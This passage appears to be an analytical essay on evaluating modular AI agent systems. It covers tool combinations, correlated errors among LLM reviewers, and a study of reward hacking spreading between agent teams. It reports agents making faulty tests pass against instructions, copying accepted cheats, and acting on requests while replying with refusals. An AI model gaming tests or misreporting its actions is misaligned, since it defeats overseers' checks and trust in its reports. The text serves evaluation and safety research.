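If a system consists of services, testers can examine each part separately and log every call between them. For a toxicity predictor, a log entry would contain the molecule, the predictor's version and the score. When the final answer is wrong, an engineer can replay the recorded input to check whether the predictor's score was wrong. If it wasn't, the fault is in how the controller chose or used the result. Drexler also wanted developers to limit what information each part receives, what it can remember and how much computing it can use. Developers can set and check these limits without understanding how the model works inside.

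Tests of separate parts miss what an agent can do by combining them. For example, a language model that is bad at predicting toxicity could use a toxicity predictor, which can't plan, to search for highly toxic compounds, although neither part would have looked dangerous alone. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of tools. Biomni, the biomedical system that Drexler cited, has 150 specialized tools, which form 11,175 pairs, and an agent can call more than two tools in any order.

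A capability evaluation has to cover the agent together with its tools. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, a benchmark score applies to a particular pairing of model and harness, because the same model can behave differently with other tools, checks or numbers of retries. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends tests of the bare model for a narrower purpose, comparing language models inside a fixed system, so that better engineering doesn't count as a better model. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must evaluate models in a way that matches their expected use, for example by adapting the scaffolding and tools, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

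The evaluation also has to record what the agent did, since its final message can be misleading. Seah and colleagues based their judgments on the task, the agent's reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the final output. In some of the Hindi tests, an agent carried out a request and then replied with a refusal, so a tester who read only the reply would have scored the agent as safe.

An agent can look safe only because it is incompetent, which is a particular problem if someone later gives it a specialist model. In the same exercise, one agent handled sensitive information about 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analyzed the Farsi results suspected that the agent was just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, where the team also saw more failed tool calls. A good Farsi translation model might remove that accidental protection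 without any change to the general model.

Faulty test environments can hide ability in the same way. On the cybersecurity tasks, the two agents ran into virtual machine bugs on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, and a more capable agent would probably have worked around the bugs, but the measured success rates may be too low. Removal tests have the same problem, because a badly connected specialist looks like one the agent doesn't need.

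### When the checker shares the builder's mistakes

Drexler wanted several systems to propose solutions, others to criticize them, and opposing teams to attack and defend a design, so that people would not have to check everything themselves. He stressed that this requires independent contributors, and called diversity among the systems essential. One general agent that builds many narrow models weakens that independence because it can repeat a mistake in all of them, and a reviewer with similar training may overlook it.

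Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of making a certain mistake in any model it builds, and it builds 100. If the mistakes are independent, one model will be faulty on average, and the chance that more than five are faulty is below 1 in 1,000. If the agent applies one shared technique to every model, the average is still one, but there is a 99 percent chance that none is faulty and a 1 percent chance that all of them are. However, a shared record makes the repair easier, because engineers can look up which models use the technique.

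Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 10 percent of its models and a reviewer misses 10 percent of those mistakes. If the two err independently, 1 percent of models are faulty and pass review. If half of the agent's mistakes come from a misconception that the reviewer shares, and the reviewer therefore misses all of that half, the figure rises to 5.5 percent. The reviewer's average accuracy on a general test would not reveal this difference.

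Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third for random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. The overlap was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the vote did not always select it.

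Using a reviewer from another company may therefore help less than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar problem in programming. One agent wrote code, and four others reviewed its security, correctness, efficiency and readability over five rounds. An ordinary program then searched the code for known security flaws. Review cut the overall rate of flaws by up to half. But some kinds of flaw became more common in the code that the reviewers rated ready to use, including one that lets an attacker redirect a visitor to another website. Several of these problems appeared with different language models, and mixing models from different families did not remove them.

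These experiments used language models on exams and ordinary code, so they don't measure how often an agent repeats a mistake across narrow models. They do suggest that a second general model is a weaker check than it appears, even when it comes from a different company. Tests that don't rely on a language model's judgment are more independent. For example, a new ad ranker can be tested on clicks that arrived after its training, and a kernel's output can be compared bit by bit with the expected output. Narrow models often suit such tests because their output is easy to score. A specialist with its own training data could also check a general model's work better than another general model would.

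### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also lose their independence while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models to test whether agents copy cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent was counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

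In the main team experiment, groups of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds. Between rounds, the software added everyone's code to a file the whole team could read and marked each program as accepted if it had passed the visible tests, or rejected if not. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

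A third of team agents also cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty file and were not given the sentence.

Catching a cheat only partly stopped later agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved just 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, almost always marked as rejected, also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Agents may have taken the file both as permission to cheat and as instructions for doing so, since every honest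 solution failed and the cheat showed one that passed.

Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the file had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it had. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed.

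The results varied between models, and the setting was artificial. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with an impossible test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. The 94 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents at Meta or YouTube would cheat, but it does show that how an agent behaves alone can be a very poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

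The finding fits neither reading well. Each of these agents had a small, bounded task and at most 20 tool calls, as a service would, so bounded tasks did not keep the agents independent. But the teams also lacked the conditions that Drexler thought would prevent collusion. He expected collusion to be easier among similar systems with shared histories, whose repeated actions are visible to all, and harder among many different systems that each see only what their own task requires. The agents in a team were copies of one model reading a common file, so they could lose their independence through copying alone, without conspiring.

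He suggested using fixed systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next. Vaid has some evidence that this would help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had first worked with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

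Removing the memory would hurt A-MLE, because its best results came from reusing techniques that its shared record listed as successful on similar models. But if a ranker scored well because of leaked validation data, the record could list its technique as a success, and later sessions might apply it to other models. Engineers review the results and can inspect each entry, whereas Vaid's teams had no one to do this. Meta could measure the remaining risk by adding a technique that scored well because of leaked data to a copy of the record, running new sessions on several models, and counting how many sessions adopt it, how many report the leak, and how many of the resulting proposals the engineers approve.
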